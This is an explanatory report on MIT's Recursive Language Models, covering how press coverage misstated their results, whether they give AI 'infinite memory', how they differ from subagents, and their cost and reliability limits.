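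Perhaps the newsletter's writer named GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5 because the same issue had a story about GPT-5.2 Pro solving a mathematical problem, or because the writer assumed that a new paper must have used the newer model. The newsletter's claim about RAG is better supported. On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM with GPT-5 scored 91.33 and the agent with keyword search scored 51.

The newsletter also described inputs "100x larger than native 100k-token limits", but GPT-5 takes 272,000 tokens. The claim matches the paper's 10 million tokens, the best-known figure in the coverage, only because it uses the wrong limit. The 100,000 may come from eWeek or a shared source, because eWeek gave it as the rough point at which performance "tanks". If so, a rough threshold for where accuracy drops had become a hard limit on input length.

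The newsletter was mostly right about the saving in computation, but it credited the saving to reading only the relevant snippets. Splitting the text would reduce computation even if the sub-calls read all of it. In a standard language model, part of the computation grows with the square of the input's length. Cutting a text of *n* tokens into *k* equal pieces and reading each one separately reduces that part from *n*² to *k* × (*n*/*k*)², or *n*²/*k*. With 20 pieces, it falls to a twentieth.

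It ended by saying that MIT and Prime Intellect had together released software called "RLM-Core" for use across clusters of AI chips. MIT's code is called `rlm`, with a smaller version called `rlm-minimal`, and it runs by default on an ordinary computer.

### From a method to a prompt

Dominguez instead offered readers of The AI Corner a prompt to paste into ChatGPT, advertising "reported gains above 100%". The RLM did gain that much on some tests (its CodeQA score rose 158%, from 24 to 62), but it had the text in a REPL and used code to read it. The MIT researchers never tested Dominguez's prompt, so their percentages can't be applied to it. Further down, he acknowledged that a chat box can't fully recreate the system and that readers could only "steal the operating pattern". He also gave sound advice that most of the other writers left out: for short, simple questions, an ordinary prompt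 is faster and often better.

Social media posts dropped the qualification. The gu-log post criticizes threads on X that promised a "110% improvement with ONE PROMPT", and points out that an RLM needs a place to run code and software to coordinate the calls. Blockchain.News published what looks like the same story under the name "recursive meta-cognition", crediting the 110% to MIT and describing ChatGPT as behaving like a panel of experts. Instead of the RLM paper, the article cites *Tree of Thoughts* as its research basis. That 2023 paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues is about a different technique, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning before it answers.

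The gu-log post is right about the prompt but makes a large error of its own. It claims that GPT-5-mini, run as an RLM, keeps a score of 60–80% on OOLONG-Pairs up to a million tokens, and celebrates this as a small model beating a big one. In the paper's main test, GPT-5 was the root model and GPT-5-mini handled only the sub-calls, so GPT-5 was on both sides of the comparison.

### Outside the technology press

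No large general news organization appears to have covered the method before May 2026, but it did reach some readers outside the field. On 26 January, the law firm CMS explained it to clients in *How AI uses recursion to conquer long-context prompts* (2026). The firm's examples included huge legal files and medical images, although MIT tested the method only on text.

Scientific American profiled Zhang in June 2026, in a series on young American scientists that the drug company Regeneron helped pay for. The writer, Deni Ellis Béchard, focused more on Zhang than on the tests and gave no figures. The profile describes RLMs as "solving" context rot in one paragraph and "working around" it in the next, and the second description is closer to the evidence.

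In the profile, Béchard compared the method to ChatGPT opening other ChatGPT windows, giving each a task and combining the results. This is a fair description of sub-calls and easier to follow than most of the trade press's explanations. But it leaves out the stored prompt and the code that reads it, which let an RLM accept a text too long for its context window.

Zhang also explains context rot in an unusual way in the profile, describing a model that can do task A and task B separately but does worse when it gets both at once. The Chroma researchers measured a slightly different effect, that of longer input on performance at a single task. Zhang told Béchard that he was now turning RLMs from a proof of concept into trained systems and studying whether small models run this way could rival the largest ones. He expected new models to begin having an effect within a year.

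## Does the method give AI "infinite memory"?

The method doesn't give AI infinite memory in the sense most readers would understand the phrase. An RLM can work with a very large text during one task, but it doesn't remember earlier conversations, and the underlying model learns nothing lasting from what it reads. The amount of text it can handle is also finite, and time and money limit it long before storage does.

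### Who used the phrase

eWeek's article of 13 January 2026 uses the words "infinite memory" only in the description of the picture at the top. Its headline credited MIT with having "just solved AI's memory problem". The 'picture and text both came from The Neuron, an AI newsletter and eWeek's sister publication. Grant Harvey, The Neuron's lead writer, wrote the text for the newsletter and eWeek republished it, so the two versions are one account.

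In the body of the article, Harvey argued nearly the opposite of the headline. Harvey wrote that the fix was to "stop trying to remember everything", and that the researchers had asked how to make a model search better, not remember more. Harvey used the narrower term "working memory" for what fills up when a model reads a long text, and correctly explained that the method keeps the text outside the model.

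Harvey compared an ordinary model to someone trying to read a whole encyclopedia before answering a question, and an RLM to the same person with a searchable library and some research assistants. This comparison is better than the one about turning to page 47, because the assistants correspond to the sub-calls. But Harvey's assistants "fetch exactly what's needed", whereas in a test like OOLONG they would have to read the entire library.

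Generative AI Newsletter had the same mismatch between headline and text. Its headline was about solving AI's memory problem, while the text said MIT had released a model that navigates data instead of memorizing it. At that point, MIT had released only software for running existing models.

It is unconfirmed whether the Russian news sites 3DNews, Sibnet and Rambler also used the phrase "infinite memory", or whether they shared a source. In January, *От теории до production* ("From theory to production"), a long guide on the developer site Habr, made a related promise to Russian programmers. It promotes RLM-Toolkit, a free software library for working with "contexts of arbitrary length".

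The guide is unreliable on the MIT results. One of its tables, credited to the paper, shows accuracy on OOLONG-Pairs falling from 58% at 32,000 tokens to less than 0.1% at a million. In the paper, the RLM scores 58 and GPT-5 alone scores 0.04, both on the same 32,000-token inputs. The guide's author seems to have combined the two scores into a single curve.

### Three kinds of memory

"Memory" can mean several things in a language model, and the headlines didn't specify which one MIT had improved. Researchers still considered the wider question open. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey that Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) posted the day after eWeek's article, asked how far models still are from human memory and connected memory with reasoning, adaptability and faithfulness to a given text.

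The kind of memory an RLM extends is the **text available during one task**. In the complaint-letter example, the root model's code can go back to any letter or label until the run ends.

This memory lasts only as long as the task. Zhang and colleagues call the REPL "persistent", by which they mean that its variables survive from one step to the next. In their algorithm, every new prompt starts a new session, and the run ends when the code sets a final answer. If the company asked about refunds the next day, the harness would load the letters again, and the labels would be gone unless a developer had saved them.

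When most people complain that a chatbot forgets, they probably mean that it doesn't keep information between conversations. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explained in November 2025 that if a user tells a model something important today, the model won't remember it in the next conversation. Many chatbots get around this with software, separate from the model, that saves notes about the user and adds them to later prompts.

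The Habr guide illustrates the division. Besides its RLM functions, RLM-Toolkit has a module, H-MEM, that stores past conversations at four levels. The lowest level holds the raw exchanges, such as a question about the weather and the reply. The second holds summaries of related exchanges (the user asked about Moscow and St Petersburg and likes 20°C). The third holds broad topics, and the top level holds a short profile of the user, for instance as a developer interested in AI security. A programmer who thought an RLM already remembered past conversations would have had no reason to add this module.

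An RLM could still help with this kind of memory if other software kept the transcripts. Someone who exchanges 20,000 tokens a day with a chatbot would produce 7.3 million tokens in a year, which is within the range that the MIT researchers tested. The harness could load the whole record as a prompt, and the root model's code could use a keyword search to find the name of a plumber mentioned in March. A question about how the user's opinions had changed over the year would be harder, because sub-calls might have to read everything. At 25 cents per million tokens, the price implied by the researchers' estimate for GPT-5-mini, one full reading would cost about $1.80. The next such question would cost the same unless someone had saved the results of the first.

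Training stores a model's general knowledge in its weights, and running the model as an RLM does not change them. After the search for the beauty pageant winner, GPT-5's weights held no more information about her than before. An RLM still depends on the knowledge already in the weights, so GPT-5 based some of its search terms in that run on what it had learned in training about Philippine food. The researchers did change the weights of RLM-Qwen3-8B, but that training was meant to make it better at running the process, not to store the contents of documents that users would later give it.

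MIT EECS described a different MIT project that does address this third kind. The project's researchers were developing a way for a model to update itself and permanently absorb new information, which a deployed model normally can't do. Within about two months, MIT researchers had presented work on two separate memory problems, and the January headlines covered only one of them.

In the hardware sense of memory, the method's advantage is that it needs less. Dickson wrote in TechTalks that RLMs process long prompts without "massive memory costs". That is fair, because a model needs more memory on its chips as its input grows, and each call in an RLM can receive a small piece of the prompt.

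### How far from infinite?

Storing the text is the easy part. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the longest inputs in the MIT tests, about 11 million tokens, take up about 44 megabytes. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could in principle hold about 4 billion tokens.

The context window of each call stays the same size, however, and the root model's window also limits how many turns it can take. Zhang and colleagues write in a footnote that the limit on turns isn't fundamental, because the harness could move the root model's history into a variable too. The root model would then have to search that history as it searches the prompt. They add that developers will usually want to cap the number of turns anyway.

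According to *От теории до production*, RLM-Toolkit limits the depth of recursion (usually to two or three), the number of turns and the amount of money a run can spend. The guide lists these limits among the system's basic properties, along with a guarantee that every run ends. A run on a text of "arbitrary length" can therefore use up its budget and end before the model has found the answer.

The table below gives a rough idea of how fast time and cost grow with the amount of work. The estimates use pieces of 50,000 tokens, the price of 25 cents per million tokens, and ten seconds per sub-call, which was about the average in the run with 787 quiz questions. Those sub-calls were much shorter than 50,000 tokens, so real times could be longer. The costs exclude the models' replies and the root model.

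| Length of text (tokens) | Sub-calls to read it once | Cost | Time, one call after another | Sub-calls to compare every pair of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | $0.25 | 3 minutes | 190 |
| 10 million | 200 | $2.50 | 33 minutes | 19,900 |
| 100 million | 2,000 | $25 | 5.6 hours | 1,999,000 |
| 1 billion | 20,000 | $250 | 2.3 days | 199,990,000 |

Reading a text once stays affordable even when the text is very long, and running the sub-calls in parallel would shorten the wait without lowering the cost. The costs in the last column are more of a problem. They apply when a model has to judge every pair of pieces itself, for example to find contradictions anywhere in a company's contracts. Each call would read two pieces, or 100,000 tokens, for 2.5 cents. That comes to about $500 for a text of 10 million tokens and about $5 million for a billion. Some tasks allow a shortcut,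 though there is no guarantee of one. In OOLONG-Pairs, for example, sub-calls could label the entries and ordinary code could do the pairing.

Even when the text fits the budget, a model may not read everything in storage. The Habr guide illustrates this, apparently unintentionally, with a search for every SQL injection flaw (a mistake that lets an attacker slip commands into a database) in a software project of 47 files. The root model's code searches for a few telltale phrases and finds four suspicious files. It then sends only the first 8,000 characters of each of the first three to sub-calls. The fourth file stays in the session for the whole run, but no model reads it or the 43 files without the phrases.

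A person who remembers a book has normally read it, but an RLM stores a text and reads it in separate steps. The reading can fail without any sign in the answer.

### Did the researchers invite it?

Zhang and colleagues' own wording encouraged "infinite" more than "memory". In their October blog post, they aimed to handle "essentially unbounded" input. The May version of their paper opens with "arbitrarily long prompts" and later calls the system a "language model" (in their own quotation marks) "without context limitations". A journalist who turned that last phrase into "infinite" added little to its meaning.

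The technical passages are more careful. In the formal definition, the prompt *P* belongs to Σ\*, the set of all character strings of any finite length. "Arbitrarily long" therefore means that the definition sets no maximum length, not that the system can process an infinite text or will do well on every finite one.

The same passage is also worded as a wish, since the researchers write that they "would like" effectively unbounded input and output, and an "unbounded semantic horizon". By the last phrase they mean that the amount of work requiring a model's understanding can grow at least in proportion to the length of the prompt, or even to its square. Their algorithm allows this in the sense that a loop can start any number of sub-calls, but those calls still cost money, as the last column of the table shows.

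"Recursive Language Models" gives a practical reason for aiming so high, saying in its introduction that models on long jobs must routinely process "tens if not hundreds of millions of tokens". That is well beyond the paper's own longest tests, so the bold wording describes the purpose of the design better than it describes the results. The slides for the Stanford seminar in May stated that purpose more exactly, as giving "the illusion" that a model can handle infinite context.

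The phrase "infinite memory" does give lay readers the right idea about one important advantage of RLMs. Users don't have to decide in advance which parts of a long text to leave out. A detail that seemed unimportant at the start is still available in its original wording if a later step needs it. Compaction can't offer that, and people who have watched a coding assistant lose track of an instruction from an hour earlier would reasonably call the difference better memory.

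"Infinite context", the phrase in the TechTalks headline, is closer to accurate than "infinite memory" because it at least names the right kind of memory. The Batch's title, *Context As An External Variable*, is plainer and places the text outside the model, but it means little to anyone who doesn't program.

The word "memory" is a poor fit for the researchers' own comparison with a computer, in which memory corresponds to the context window. That window stays small, and the technique is meant to get the work done without enlarging it.

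## Is the idea new, or are these subagents under another name?

Each part of an RLM existed before the paper. Developers already had agents that wrote code and agents that handed work to subagents, which are separate model instances with their own context windows. It was less common to keep the user's prompt outside the model and let code start the sub-calls. This distinguished RLMs from most agents in January 2026, but much of the difference disappeared in May, when Claude Code gained a similar feature.

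### The objection on Hacker News

In early January a thread about the paper by Zhang and colleagues reached 149 points on Hacker News. In the top comment, the user Legend2440 asked, "Isn't this just subagents?" and called it a "neat idea, but not a new idea." Legend2440 wrote that developers already had one model call another to read a file and extract some information, so that the whole file wouldn't clutter the main model's context.

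Programmers had said much the same about the blog post in October, in the thread *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*. The user lukebechtel asked whether this was "just subagent architecture". Another user, fizx, couldn't see what the post added to CodeAct, an agent that acts by writing Python, or to the "task" tool in Claude Code, which starts subagents to save space in the main context window. The most favorable comment came from cs702, who was impressed that GPT-5-mini, run as an RLM, had beaten GPT-5 at lower cost, though that result doesn't settle whether the method is new.

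In January the user wiesbadener answered Legend2440 with a passage by the researchers. They accept that systems with several model calls are nothing new, but say that earlier agents divide up a task, whereas an RLM divides up the context and lets the model choose how. Another user, nostrebored, replied that managing context was one of the few good reasons to use subagents. Nostrebored seems right, because in the example of the complaint letters, splitting the letters into twenty batches divides both the text and the task.

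The user daralthus suggested a different distinction, that the subagents in an RLM all work on the same stored context. But in the standard MIT version, a sub-call gets only what the root model's code sends it.

The commenter bob1029 instead compared the method to RAG, and thought the main novelty was that the model, rather than a human programmer, designs the search. This fairly describes the task of finding the beauty pageant winner, but it doesn't fit OOLONG, where there is little to search for.

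### The researchers' reply

In their 28 January revision, Zhang and colleagues print their algorithm beside a similar-looking one that also has sub-calls, code execution and access to outside files. They point out three differences between the two.

In the rival design, the prompt goes straight into the model's context window. The model can search outside files, but the user's prompt can't be longer than the window, and the harness has to compact the history when it gets too long. An RLM instead gives the model only a variable name that refers to the prompt, which the researchers call a "symbolic handle."

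The rival agent also has to write out its final answer, so the window limits the answer too. An RLM can return a variable.

The researchers think the remaining difference, that an RLM's code can start sub-calls, may be the most important. The hypothetical system they compare it with can run code and start sub-calls, but only as separate actions. Its model has to write every request itself, which limits it to "a few explicitly verbalized tasks", while a short loop in an RLM can make thousands of requests.

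CodeAct with sub-calls, which the researchers added to their tests after December, is almost exactly the combination that fizx had named. The main difference from the RLM is that it loads the prompt into the model's context window. Keeping the prompt outside the window helped even when it would have fit. On OOLONG, where the text fits in GPT-5's window, CodeAct with sub-calls scored 40 to the RLM's roughly 56 and cost twice as much per question. On OOLONG-Pairs, it scored half as much as the RLM and cost more than three times as much.

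### Earlier methods

The researchers compare the RLM with several older systems:

| Earlier method | How it works | What it lacks, according to Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReSum | Summarizes an agent's history from time to time | Fine detail, which the summaries can lose |
| MemWalker | Turns a long text into a tree that the model navigates | Fine detail, for the same reason |
| MemGPT | Moves text between the context window and an outside store | Full control by the model over its own context |
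| CodeAct | Acts by writing and running code | A prompt stored outside the window |
| THREAD, Context Folding, ReDel and others | Let the model decide when to make sub-calls | A way to take in more text than the model's window holds |
| Claude Code's subagents, as of 2025 | Take on parts of a main agent's job | Sub-calls that code can start in a loop |

The idea of solving a problem in pieces is older than most of these. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, credit two methods from 2023, Least-to-Most Prompting and Decomposed Prompting, which showed that an unmodified model can solve longer and harder problems when separate calls each handle a small part. In the January thread, NitpickLawyer recalled that BabyAGI, an agent from around 2023, had also tried recursion, but models weren't good enough then to make it work.

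The step from CodeAct to an RLM also seems to have been short. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) takes a CodeAct-like agent that reasons in words and runs Python in a REPL, and lets its code call new copies of the agent. The paper notes that the result resembles an RLM. Its contribution is a way to train models to use this setup.

### Counting 10,000 lines

A simple task shows how much the third difference matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a file has 10,000 customer messages, one to a line and about 30 tokens each, and someone wants to know how many belong in each of six categories. The file has 300,000 tokens, more than GPT-5 can read at once.

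An agent with ordinary subagents can't copy the messages into its requests, because it would have to write out all 300,000 tokens. But if the subagents can open the file, the agent only needs to tell each one which lines to read and what to do with them. The table assumes 40 tokens for each such request and two for each label.

| How the main model delegates | Tokens it writes | Tokens it gets back | Tokens it writes for 1 million lines |
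|---|---|---|---|
| One written request per line | 400,000 | 20,000 | 40 million |
| One written request per 100 lines | 4,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| A program that loops over batches of 100 lines | About 150 | About 50 | About 150 |

The agent can't write a request for every line, because the requests alone would overflow its context window, but it can write one for every hundred lines. It would then start 100 subagents, where the program would start 100 sub-calls, and there is no reason to expect either approach to produce better labels than the other.

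The agent then has to count the 10,000 labels in its context window. It could count them itself and risk a mistake, or copy them all into code. It could also have each subagent return six totals, but then it would depend on 100 separate counts and still have to add up 600 numbers. The program instead keeps the labels in a list and counts them with one line of ordinary code.

For 10,000 lines, then, the loop is mainly more convenient and reliable. For a million lines it is necessary, because even the batched requests would no longer fit. Lumer and Paul (2026) point out in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* that a script also avoids the cap model providers place on tool calls per turn, which can limit how many subagents a model requests at once.

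All these differences disappear if a coding agent can run a program that starts subagents, because the agent can then write the same loop, keep the labels in the program's variables and receive six numbers at the end.

### When coding agents could do the same

Claude Code gained this ability in May 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts, written by Claude, that run "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents" in one session. According to Anthropic's documentation, the scripts are in JavaScript and run in the background. According to a separate guide, *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, the script contains the loop and stores the intermediate results, and Claude's context window receives only the final answer. This is very close to the third difference in the MIT paper.

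Other developers recognized what mattered in the design. In *Dynamic Workflow*, a set of instructions for the Hermes coding agent, Teknium writes that the gain comes from letting a script keep track of the plan and the subagents' results so that they don't fill the model's context window, not from running more subagents. In November Zhang and colleagues wrote that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had both "adopted these features", though they trace the features to CodeAct as well as to RLMs. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic took the idea from MIT. *Spine* (2026) describes Codex as using something more like ordinary delegation, in which a parent thread starts child sessions and gets their results back.

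The remaining difference is that an RLM automatically stores every prompt outside the model, whereas a coding agent gets the same benefit only if someone puts the text in a file. That can matter a great deal, as OpenCode's results with and without a file showed.

Subagents can also do things that a standard sub-call can't, such as open files and search the web. Lumer and Paul, who work at the accounting firm PwC, built a system in which a script starts full agents instead of plain model calls. It scored 81.4% on 199 OOLONG questions with texts of up to 4 million tokens, against 71.8% for a single Codex agent and 64.4% for an RLM, all using GPT-5. Lumer and Paul took the two lower scores from an earlier study and didn't measure what their own system cost. They also write that the RLM couldn't run code, although running code is how an RLM reads its prompt. Still, the result suggests that the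 standard sub-call was not the best part of the MIT design.

Zhang has since worked on combining the two approaches. *Prime Agent*, an August 2026 paper by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, presents a coding agent built around the RLM. They criticize other coding agents for relying on compaction and on fixed formats for calling tools.

### Is one level of sub-calls recursive?

In the January thread, lelanthran argued that subagents aren't recursive unless they can call subagents of their own. Two other users then noticed that the paper used a recursion depth of 1. One of them, johnnyfived, wrote "So it's just subagents..?" and asked how anyone could call that recursive. A commenter in October had called the name "a little disingenuous" for the same reason.

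The critics have a point about the name, but that doesn't settle whether deeper recursion would add anything. The slides from the Stanford seminar include a theoretical result that "shallow recursion isn't enough". If each call can hold *S* tokens and the depth is 1, the system can solve only problems that take between *S* and *S*² steps. This result applies to an idealized model that has only its stack of calls. The code in an RLM can also loop and store results, and Zhang and colleagues describe depth 1 as equally expressive, meaning that an RLM can solve the same problems at depth 1 as at greater depths.

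Recursion can still make problems easier. In November the researchers gave RLM-27B, a model they had trained to act as the root, chains of four tasks in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. The model completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked through each one in a single run. A hint to use recursion lowered this to 47.2%. After further training taught it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh RLM, it completed 77.5%.

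### The harness and what a model learns

In a blog post of 20 July, *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) move on to a different argument for the method. They argue that the harness affects how far a model's training carries over to new problems. They say today's models are poor at "compositional generalization", the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem by combining familiar steps, so developers have to keep building new training tasks for every field and every length of job.

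The argument follows from an April post, *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026), which proposed that existing models are already good enough for the next big advance and that people use individual calls to them badly. The July post adds a reason why better management should also help with training.

A model might learn to sort and count the entries in a 32,000-token list and then get a list of 256,000 tokens. An ordinary agent that reads the longer list, or builds up a long history while working on it, has an input unlike anything in its training. In an RLM, the root model can write the same loop as before. The loop needs eight times as many iterations, but each sub-call still receives a batch of the usual size. Zhang and Khattab call this "locally in-distribution", meaning that each call gets a familiar kind of input even when the whole task is new.

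To test the idea, they trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, only on short tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The newsletter writer maeste reported that in the July post the RLM handled tasks 8 to 32 times longer and came close to or beat GPT-5.5. The November paper has a wider range, from 2 to 64 times. At the top of that range, the model was trained on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and tested on texts of 2 to 4 million.

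Zhang and colleagues trained the same model in four set-ups: on its own, in CodeAct with the text stored externally, in a coding agent named Pi, and as an RLM. On its own, the model often learned the short tasks better than the RLM did, but the improvement didn't carry over to the long ones. The RLM learned more slowly, and its scores on short and long tasks rose together. CodeAct also did well where code alone could solve the problem.

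The results for Pi are the most relevant to the Hacker News objection, because Pi had subagents and kept the text in a file. On tasks like OOLONG, it learned habits that worked only on short texts, such as having subagents read a fixed portion of the data or writing out long lists by hand. This supports the claim that starting sub-calls from code is different from requesting them one by one. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though, because the researchers trained both Pi's main agent and its subagents, but only the RLM's root model.

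Training also carried over between subjects. For instance, a model trained to rank documents by writing style got better at ranking mathematical problems, and the RLM gained more from this than the other setups did.

The effect was much weaker when the new tasks had a different structure. Practice on the short tasks raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5 on eight harder tests. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 15.3 to 22.3 as an RLM, about the same as the 22.6 it scored without a harness.

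RLM-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, did better, averaging 58.5 and using about half as many tokens. But it was trained on artificial tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 designed after receiving sample problems from each of the eight tests. Its score is good evidence that developers can cheaply train a root model for kinds of work they know in advance, but weaker evidence that the model's skills carry over to other kinds of work.

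Others have started to check the argument. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, reports that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the benefit with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Hurley also tested whether a trained model would use a familiar strategy on a task that needs a different one, and found that it did so no more than the untrained model.

Maeste called the July results "formal proof" that this kind of generalization comes from the harness, not the model's weights. But the results are experimental, and the training that produced them changed the weights. Maeste also wrote that the harness matters more than the model, which goes well beyond what Zhang and Khattab tested. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran each model in two coding harnesses on 80 programming tasks and found no clear average difference. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the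 tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither harness was an RLM and Arjmandi didn't train the models, so these figures don't contradict the July argument, but they suggest that switching between ordinary coding harnesses makes little difference on its own.

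## Can a company be organised like a Recursive Language Model?

A company can copy the way an RLM divides up a large pile of similar documents. Exam boards already do something similar when they send each marker a batch of scripts and a marking scheme. The method is a much weaker guide to running a whole company, because employees remember earlier work, know things their manager doesn't, and can object to a badly designed task.

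### The exchange in Japan

In Japan in January 2026, Yuichi Kawasaki reportedly interpreted the method as a model for organizations and management, and Ryo Shimizu of FreeAI answered in a column on the site WirelessWire. The exchange is unconfirmed, as are the two men's arguments and whether Shimizu agreed.

Kawasaki's background is unconfirmed too. Shimizu is probably the AI specialist in *Shimizu Ryō*, a short 2017 profile on Nippon.com, though it doesn't mention FreeAI. The specialist in the profile was born in 1976, worked for Dwango from 1998, founded the company UEI in 2003, and wrote an introductory book on AI.

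The comparison below is a separate analysis, not the work of either man. It returns to the example of the 10,000 complaint letters, with a manager in place of the root model and twenty clerks in place of the sub-calls.

### What carries over

The Stanford seminar slides list three essential components of an RLM: a name that stands for the prompt, a session that keeps intermediate answers, and the ability to call models from code. Each has a rough counterpart in an office.

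The name corresponds to the label on a filing room. The manager knows where the letters are and how many there are. She reads two or three, writes an instruction for the clerks and never opens the rest. Anyone in charge of a large organization has to work roughly this way, since nobody could read everything it produces.

The stored answers correspond to a spreadsheet. The clerks' labels go into it, a formula counts them by month, and the manager looks at twelve numbers. In a standard RLM the sub-calls have no access to the stored answers, so a company that copied the method faithfully would bar the clerks from the spreadsheet and from each other's letters. Few companies would want to do that without a special reason such as privacy.

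The third component corresponds to a standing rule, such as "each clerk takes the next 500 letters", in place of twenty separate conversations. One question in the slides is whether a subagent lives inside or outside the REPL. Most agent systems, according to the slides, treat it as a tool outside. In the office, that is roughly the difference between clerks who enter their results in the spreadsheet and clerks who report to the manager. She could manage twenty clerks either way, but if 2,000 reported to her, she would have no time for anything else.

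In a company, deeper recursion would mean adding middle managers, each with their own spreadsheet and clerks. GPT-5 scored better at depth 3, but that isn't a good argument for more layers of management, because the MIT tests involved no people and an RLM's layers exist only while it answers one question.

### What doesn't carry over

The largest difference is probably that a clerk can question the task. Suppose a clerk has read ten letters, finds that many complain of a parcel that was both late and broken, and doesn't know whether to count those as late. The clerk can ask the manager, who decides and gives everyone a clearer instruction.

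A sub-call could put the same question in its reply, but the code in the worked example is written for one word per line. It would store the question as a label, with the same result as a skipped letter. A developer can have the code show odd replies to the root model, which can then rewrite the instruction, but someone, or the root model, has to plan for that in advance.

This is less of a problem for an RLM than for a company, because an RLM can repeat the work quickly and cheaply. At a minute per letter, the clerks would need about 167 hours between them. On the rough assumptions used earlier for longer texts, twenty sub-calls could read the same letters in around three minutes for about 25 cents. If the instruction is bad, the root model can change it and run the loop again. A manager who gave a bad instruction would waste a full day's work by twenty people, so she has far more reason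 to want clerks who speak up early.

Clerks also remember earlier letters. A clerk who read an angry letter on Monday may recognize the customer's name on Thursday, when a second letter withdraws the complaint. If the two letters went to different clerks, they might still make the connection while talking over lunch. Sub-calls can't make such chance connections, because each one starts with no memory of the others.

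One advantage of starting fresh is that the first 500 letters can't affect how anyone reads the next 500. A tired clerk who has read forty complaints about the same courier may not read the forty-first properly.

A company hires people partly because they know things the manager doesn't. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper describes a model that calls *itself* on snippets of the prompt. Taken literally, this is a manager who delegates to copies of herself, with the same general knowledge and probably many of the same blind spots. In the GPT-5 experiments, the sub-calls went to a smaller, cheaper model, so the manager was delegating to less able staff. A warehouse clerk might point out that the late parcels in March all followed a flood, which no letter mentions. A sub-call could supply that fact only if it was in the text, in the instruction or in what the model had learned in training.

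Finally, employees have personal motives. A clerk may want a promotion, dislike the manager, or play down complaints about a friend's department, and companies put a lot of effort into pay, supervision and trust for that reason. Most of these problems don't arise in an RLM. The root model's code still has to check the sub-calls' work for mistakes, but when a sub-call labels 500 letters, ambition and friendship don't affect the labels. A manager who borrowed the RLM's division of labor would get no help from it with employees' motives.

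## Does the method remove the limit on how much a model can read?

An RLM removes the limit on how much text a user can put in a prompt, but not the limit on how much a model can read in one call. A very long text therefore needs many calls, any of which can go wrong, and the root model can still fill its own context window while managing them. In tests outside MIT, the method helped most with long texts that need close reading. It often did worse than the plain model when the text already fit in the context window.

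### The April articles

Two articles from April 2026 presented the method as a way past the context limit, on thin evidence. (A third, on the site awesomeagents.ai, reportedly said the same, but its evidence is unconfirmed.)

The first is *Recursive AI* (Tran, 2026), posted on 8 April on the blog of Dataiku, which sells software for building AI systems. Tran says "early research" showed "substantially better performance", but gives no figures and names no paper. In the method Tran describes, the model calls search tools, databases and document browsers repeatedly until it has enough to answer. This is RAG done in several rounds, not the MIT method. Tran lists code execution among the tools but leaves out the stored prompt and the sub-calls.

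Tran covers the drawbacks better. A system that makes twenty retrieval calls will be noticeably slower and more expensive than one that makes two. If the answer is wrong, engineers have to replay the whole search to learn whether the cause was a bad query, a missed document or faulty reasoning. Tran then recommends Dataiku's platform for these problems.

The second article, gentic.news' *MIT's RLM Handles 10M+ Tokens, Outperforms RAG on Long-Context Benchmarks* (2026), appeared on 23 April with the label "AI-Generated". A note at the bottom claims "multiple verified sources", but the only source the article names is a tweet from an account called HowToAI_. It wrongly reported that the code wasn't public yet. It also said that an RLM costs less than an ordinary long prompt, although the RLM cost about twice as much as GPT-5 alone on the test behind its headline score.

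gentic.news warned that the comparison might come from one specific test and advised developers not to abandon RAG yet. These warnings appear well below the headline, so a reader in a hurry would take the headline's claim as settled.

### A 1,450-fold improvement?

gentic.news divided the RLM's score of 58.00 by GPT-5's 0.04 and called the result "a 1,450x improvement". The division is correct, but both scores come from OOLONG-Pairs, where the inputs fit in GPT-5's window and GPT-5 alone scored almost zero. The ratio therefore doesn't measure a general gain or test the context limit.

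The ratio would have dropped to 25 if GPT-5 alone had scored 2.3, as in the earlier example of a correct list that stops after 100 pairs. GPT-5's answers would still have been useless, and the RLM's would have been the same. Qwen3-Coder's ratio on this test is 385, although its RLM score is only 23.1.

On the other tests, the ratio for GPT-5 ranges from about 1 on S-NIAH to 2.6 on CodeQA, except on BrowseComp-Plus, where it is infinite because the baseline is zero.

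### What still limits an RLM

The first limit is the root model's context window, which can still fill up when the printed output is shortened. *π²* (2026), a paper on training models to reason over long texts, tried the method using version 0.1.1 of the public `rlms` package. More than half of the RLM results were incomplete because the context overflowed, which is the problem the method was meant to solve. The overflow may have been a fault in one early version, and the paper warns that its comparison with RLMs is unfair for that reason.

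The root model can also split the text badly. Zhang and colleagues grouped GPT-5's runs on OOLONG by how it first divided up the task. Runs often recovered from a poor first attempt, but that attempt still mattered for the score. Adding sample runs to the instructions improved both the first attempt and the score, even when the samples were unrelated to the task. How much an RLM can handle therefore depends partly on the examples it is given.

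Even a sensible plan for splitting the text can cut a sentence or a letter in half. One remedy is to let neighboring pieces overlap, so that anything near a cut appears whole in at least one of them. This works for finding a passage, but for counting, the code also has to detect when two sub-calls have counted the same letter.

How mistakes in the sub-calls add up depends on the task. If an answer requires every sub-call to be right, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the method would succeed 82% of the time with 20 sub-calls, 13% with 200, and almost never with 2,000.

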